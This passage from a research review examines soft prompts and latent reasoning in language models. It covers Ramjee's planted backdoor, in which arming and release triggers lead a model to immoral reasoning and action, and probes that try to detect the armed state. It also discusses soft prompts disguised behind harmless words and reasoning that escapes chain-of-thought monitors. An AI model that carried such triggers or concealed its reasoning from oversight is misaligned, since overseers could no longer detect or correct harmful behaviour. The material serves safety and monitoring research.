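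Across 200 of the expert's solutions, the trained prompt reduced the average gap from 0.225 to 0.030, or by 86.8%. Before training, the same 256 vectors were embeddings of randomly chosen tokens, and they reduced the gap by 2%. The trained prompt reduced the gap mainly by making the model check its work. It raised the probabilities of "But", "Check" and the question mark, and lowered those of "So" and "Thus".

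Written instructions hardly helped. An instruction to question and check each intermediate result before moving on closed 2.1% of the gap, about the same as the untrained vectors. A longer version closed 1.6%, and a neutral request to read the problem carefully closed 1.1%. Switching the model to high reasoning effort closed none of it.

The effect depends on what the vectors have learned, since those that closed 2% of the gap and those that closed 86.8% differ only in their training. However, Zhang and colleagues tried only a few short instructions, and a well-chosen prompt with worked examples might do much better. Vectors could also score well on this measure by making the model sound like the expert without making its answers right, but accuracy rose from 76.5% to 89.7%, so they probably did more than copy the style.

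They then stopped parts of the text from attending to the soft prompt. When only the solution tokens could attend to it, 80% of its effect on the gap remained. When only the input tokens could, 33% remained. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the two routes partly duplicate each other. With both blocked, about 1% remained.

A further test by Zhang and colleagues bears on the idea that a prefix can only add a fixed bias. At one early layer, they replaced what each solution token received from the prompt with the average across those tokens. The remaining effect fell from 80% to 28%, so different tokens must get different information from the vectors. Petrov and colleagues found that their trained prefixes made very little use of this ability, so a well-supervised prompt of 256 vectors may work quite differently. All these measurements come from a single soft prompt, without error estimates.

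The same prompt's vectors ended with a cosine similarity of 0.999 to their starting directions, yet the frozen model's behaviour changed a great deal. A small shift can be enough if the optimiser has a good signal to follow. The movement estimates for TTSV therefore can't show that its training was useless, though they do show that its content tests may have had little to remove.

### Why the results differ

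Prompt length explains the least about performance, though it is the most obvious difference between the methods (256 vectors against 20 or fewer). When Zhang and colleagues tried shorter prompts for GPT-OSS, two vectors recovered 51% of the expert's gain, eight recovered 74% and 32 recovered 90%. By this measure, two well-trained vectors add about seven points of accuracy, more than TTSV, LTPO or SoftCoT gained with any number of vectors on MATH-500 in the re-run.

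Supervision matters much more. Each expert solution gives the optimiser a target token at every position, and the GPT-OSS prompts were trained on nearly 29,000 of these solutions. LTPO gets 20 reward values per problem. TTSV gets a signal at every token, but that signal comes from the model's own certainty and adds no information from outside the model. When 31% of the expert's solutions were wrong, the prompt still recovered 90.5% of the gain, compared with 96.1% when all were correct. This suggests that the vectors learn a way of working more than particular answers.

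The models also had different amounts of room to improve. Zhang and colleagues chose frozen models that had not yet been through the expert's reinforcement learning, so they knew that a better version was possible. The Qwen team had already used reinforcement learning on the Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models before releasing them. If a soft prompt could mainly have added a habit of checking, those models may already have had it.

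SoftCoT only partly fits this explanation. It learns from worked solutions too, but these are GSM8K's own short solutions to easy problems, and a model that already gets 85% or 95% of such problems right can learn little from them.

Xu, Chen and Chen's *How You Begin is How You Reason* (May 2026) also belongs on the supervised side, because it uses known answers to train prefixes that are meant to make a model explore. Correctness is a much better guide than confidence, so these prefixes have a real chance of learning which beginnings lead to correct answers. But random vectors can also make a model's attempts more varied, so a test of whether the learned content matters should compare the trained prefixes with an equal number of random ones, on both Pass@N and single-attempt accuracy.

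### A decisive test

So far, the studies with random and scrambled controls have found almost no gain to explain, and the study with large gains has no such controls for accuracy. A decisive test would apply these controls to a soft prompt that clearly works. The GPT-OSS mathematics prompt is a good candidate because it gained 13 points on a model using its own chat format. Every condition below would use the same text and decoding settings.

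| Condition | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| No vectors | The baseline |
| 256 copies of a placeholder embedding | The effect of extra positions |
| Random vectors with the lengths of the trained ones | The effect of injection at the right scale |
| The starting vectors before training | What training itself added |
| The trained vectors with their numbers permuted | Whether the directions matter |
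| Vectors trained for another subject | Whether the content is specific to mathematics |
| Vectors trained on the frozen model's own correct solutions | What the expert added, with equal training |

The last condition controls for compute by using the same number of updates and solutions, but nothing in its data comes from the expert. The conditions must also have the same amount of selection. If the trained prompt is the best of 13 checkpoints, the random condition should be the best of 13 draws, and researchers should choose both on problems that they don't use for the final score.

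The share of the gain that depends on learned content is then:

(trained − random) / (trained − no vectors)

If the scores are 76% without vectors, 78% with random ones and 90% with the trained prompt, the share of the gain that depends on learned content is 12/14, or 86%. If random vectors reach 88%, the share is 14%. The permuted vectors help check whether unfamiliar input is disrupting the model. If they score far below the baseline, it is, as happened with the chess model when zeros replaced its continuous thoughts, and the drop doesn't measure how much the learned content contributed.

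The test needs more problems than most of these papers use. If two conditions produce different results on 15% of problems, the difference between them has a standard error of one percentage point with 1,500 problems and 1.7 points with 500. Testing five prompts trained from different seeds and five random draws would show how much the result depends on the particular vectors. Researchers should report that variation separately from the sampling error.

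For TTSV, a version of the experiment that takes far less compute would answer much of this question. It would involve optimising a prefix for a base model's plain-text prompt and measuring accuracy both before the first update, when the prefix is still random, and after the last.

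## Can anyone read what the vectors say?

With TTSV, LTPO and SoftCoT, the model still writes out its reasoning, so a person can follow the solution but can't see how the vectors influenced it. With Coconut and CODI, some or all of the reasoning steps never become text, so anyone who wants to check them has to recover them from the vectors.

### Looking up the nearest words

The simplest way to read a soft prompt is to find the token whose embedding is closest to each vector. Lester and colleagues tried this on their trained prompts and found that the five tokens nearest to a vector usually had related meanings. Prompts for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, were often close to "science", "technology" and "engineering", and about a fifth of BoolQ's questions are about nature or science. But the nearest words made little sense when read in order. According to *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*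 (2025), replacing the vectors with their nearest words loses the entire gain in performance.

The nearest words can also be thoroughly misleading, as Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Prompt Waywardness*. They trained soft prompts for a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on five text classification tasks, with a loss that had two parts:

loss = error on the task + γ × distance from a chosen text

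The chosen texts were random sentences or instructions for unrelated tasks. With γ at 0.01, the nearest words reproduced the chosen text almost exactly on four of the tasks, and accuracy fell only slightly, for example from 92.4% to 91.9% on the sentiment of film reviews. A vector with more than a thousand dimensions can move a long way before another word becomes the closest, so the optimiser can still adjust it considerably to suit the task.

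Khashabi and colleagues searched for misleading prompts, so ordinary ones may be less misleading. But the lookup can't show that a prompt is safe. The researchers warn that an attacker could hide a harmful prompt behind harmless words.

The lookup is even less useful for the reasoning methods, because the nearest words may only reflect where training started. The distilled GPT-OSS prompt still pointed in almost the same direction as the random tokens it started from, and TTSV's prefix also stays close to its random starting point.

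### Having a model describe the prompt

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, used the model itself to describe soft prompts in words. Their method, InSPEcT, takes the hidden states the model computes for the soft prompt at one layer and inserts them at another layer while the model processes a request to describe a task. The descriptions were more accurate for soft prompts that worked better.

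Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, found InSPEcT fragile, since most of the 1,024 possible combinations of layers in Llama-3.1-8B produce nonsense. They instead trained a copy of the model to translate soft prompts, using thousands of prompts whose tasks they knew. One soft prompt was for sorting sentences into five categories: drum, piano, violin, flute and guitar. The translator's output included all five, but also harp, cello and banjo. On classification tasks it hadn't seen, its output included 80% of the correct labels on average, while InSPEcT's included none.

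When the translations were used as prompts, they kept on average only 32% of the soft prompts' performance, so the words left out most of what the vectors did. The translator also learned from descriptions of the tasks, because nobody has a true description of the vectors. Translating a mathematics prompt as "solve the problem" would be accurate but useless for understanding the vectors.

Comparing the model's next-token probabilities with and without the vectors is more informative. This comparison revealed the habit of checking in the GPT-OSS prompt. It shows how the vectors affect a particular set of solutions without anyone having to decode them.

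### Projecting continuous thoughts onto the vocabulary

Continuous thoughts are hidden states, so the logit lens, also called vocabulary projection, can turn them into word predictions. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such tools, identifies the method's main weakness as its assumption that hidden states lie in the same space as the output vocabulary. This assumption is safest in the last layer, where Coconut takes its thoughts from.

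Zhang, Tang and colleagues plotted Coconut's vectors in Llama 3 8B and found them far from the word embeddings, which they take as a sign that the vectors are hard to interpret. But the distance is mainly a problem for the nearest-word lookup, because the model uses separate matrices for input and output, so a vector can be far from every input embedding and still project clearly onto a word. The vectors were also far from the embeddings in a model with no Coconut training, so the distance seems normal for hidden states.

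Projection works surprisingly well on arithmetic. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) applied it to Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. In one problem, someone solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The most probable tokens at three of Coconut's latent positions were 30, 40 and 70, in that order.

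Dilgren and Wiegreffe then searched the ten most probable tokens at every thought for a complete correct solution, whose steps could also use numbers from the question. They found one for 65% to 93% of the problems the models answered correctly, depending on the model, and for 24% to 36% of those answered wrongly. Without the question's numbers, the rate for correct answers fell to 65% for Coconut on GPT-2 and to between 8% and 17% for the other three models. The thoughts in those three therefore seem to hold mostly the results of steps, not their inputs.

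As a control, they looked for solutions to other problems and found them only 2% to 8% of the time. This control is too easy to pass, because those solutions use different numbers and usually end in a different answer. Wrong solutions built from the problem's own numbers would have been a stricter test.

Their second method gives better evidence. It changes a number in the question and checks whether the projected result changes to match. For example, changing 3 crosswords to 6 should turn the 30 into 60. With Coconut on GPT-2, they recovered a full chain of steps for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. Results for Coconut on Llama were up to 49 points lower.

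As Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge, these checks show that the vectors follow the calculation, but not that the answer depends on them. The swaps between arithmetic problems by Aswal and colleagues provide some evidence that it does. Coconut and CODI are trained on written solutions, which may be why their vectors resemble written steps. If a model learned to reason in vectors during pretraining, its vectors might be much harder to read.

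Vectors can contain readable information that has little effect on the answer. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes continuous thoughts as faithful encodings of reasoning steps. A simple linear map turned the thoughts into close matches for the hidden states of written steps, and the top projected token was correct 38% of the time. But removing all the thoughts changed only 10.7% of the answers. Replacing them with thoughts from another problem changed 2.5%, while the same swap with written reasoning changed 95%.

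Small edits to the thoughts, chosen to favour the right answer, changed up to 24% of answers, so the thoughts can affect the output. In normal use, however, they may mostly record a calculation the model already did while processing the question.

### A probe for misaligned reasoning

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's vectors to predict some property. It can flag a problem without translating the vectors into words, which makes it attractive for safety work. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, tested whether probes can detect misaligned reasoning in continuous thoughts, where "misaligned" means directed towards a harmful action.

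Ramjee used Coconut's curriculum to train a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. The data consisted of 12,000 social situations, each with five steps of moral reasoning and five of immoral reasoning written by GPT-4o. Ramjee also planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains certain triggers. Ramjee paired an arming trigger with immoral reasoning, and a release trigger allowed that reasoning to end in an immoral action.

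| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Action in training | Moral actions in testing, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | Moral | 94.2 |
| Arming only | Immoral | Moral | 91.7 |
| Release only | Moral | Moral | 93.8 |
| Both | Immoral | Immoral | 12.4 |

With only the arming trigger, the model behaves almost normally, but adding the release trigger would make it misbehave. A monitor that checks only the output would miss this armed state.

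The probe reads one continuous thought, z, and calculates:

p(armed) = σ(w·z + b)

Training sets w and b, and σ turns the result into a probability. Ramjee trained the probe to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger, two cases in which the model acts differently. Ramjee then tested whether the probe could distinguish prompts with only the arming trigger from prompts with neither, two cases in which the model acts almost the same. Accuracy was 89.4% on the first thought and fell steadily to 58.3% on the sixth, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Ramjee suggests that the model plans the harmful action early and then suppresses it.

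A simpler explanation is that the probe may detect traces of the arming trigger itself, which fade in later thoughts. That trigger marks the armed cases in both training and testing, and the thoughts can attend to it. Ramjee's design prevents the probe from relying on the release trigger, but not on the arming trigger. A stronger test would train the probe on some arming triggers and test it on others. It would also include a harmless trigger, which shouldn't set off the probe.

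The experiment also doesn't show that the thoughts cause the harmful action, because the model can attend to both triggers directly when it writes its answer. Inserting armed thoughts into a prompt that contains only the release trigger would test this. The test matters because a Coconut model's answer often doesn't depend on its thoughts.

Even if the probe detects misaligned reasoning, 89.4% accuracy is low for a rare problem. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 responses come from an armed state, and the probe misclassifies 10.6% of both the armed responses and the rest. It would catch about 89 of the 100 but raise nearly 10,600 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more armed cases.

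Ramjee cautions that the results may not hold for larger models, for other latent reasoning methods such as CODI, or for misalignment that arises without a planted backdoor.

### Unreadable reasoning in ordinary tokens

Reasoning can be unreadable even when it uses discrete tokens instead of continuous vectors. Ramji and colleagues trained models to reason in reserved tokens with names such as C, AE and BB, which have no meaning in any human language. In one example, the problem is to find the distance from A to B when a car drives there at 60 km/h, rests for 30 minutes and returns at 80 km/h, taking four hours in total. The written solution takes eight steps to reach the answer of 120 km, while the abstract version reaches it after 13 reserved tokens.

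Training starts by giving the model a problem, a written solution, a sequence of abstract tokens and the answer. The answer can't attend to the written solution, so anything useful in that solution has to reach it through the abstract tokens. The model then learns to generate the tokens from the problem alone. After several rounds of both steps, reinforcement learning rewards token sequences that lead to good responses.

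The trained models used a few of the tokens very often and most of them rarely, in a pattern similar to word frequencies in natural languages. Ramji and colleagues take this as a sign that the tokens stand for reusable concepts. The pattern is weak evidence for that, because random processes can also produce it.

Discrete tokens are easier to study than vectors in some ways, because researchers can count them, look for problems that share a sequence, and replace one token with another. But even a complete dictionary of token meanings could miss part of the reasoning. When the model produces the answer, it attends to the hidden states at the token positions, and these can hold more than the token's identity. In the filler experiments, for example, the hidden states at the meaningless dots held results.

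### What this means for oversight

Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by checking its actions and written reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies how well this works. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

Several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

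One reason is that models can solve harder problems without writing out their working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra needed no written steps to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better base models and some changes in architecture, and predicts that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI disputed a news story that a new technique may have made Astra's reasoning less transparent. The company said that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not by design.

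Continuous thoughts could weaken oversight further. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that models can solve some tasks only by putting their reasoning into words, which a monitor can read. Coconut reduces that need because the model can also pass results between steps as continuous thoughts. TTSV, LTPO and SoftCoT don't reduce it.

Written reasoning is not always faithful either. A model may leave out what determined its answer, or justify the answer after reaching it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* accepts that written reasoning is incomplete but argues that it can still be a valuable extra layer of safety. Dilgren and Wiegreffe similarly note that written reasoning has helped researchers notice reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

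Written steps also tend to have more influence on the answer than continuous thoughts, as the swaps by Zhang, Tang and colleagues showed. A monitor can read the text immediately and compare it with what the model does. Before reading vectors, researchers have to show that a projection or probe works on that model, and it may later fail without visible sign.
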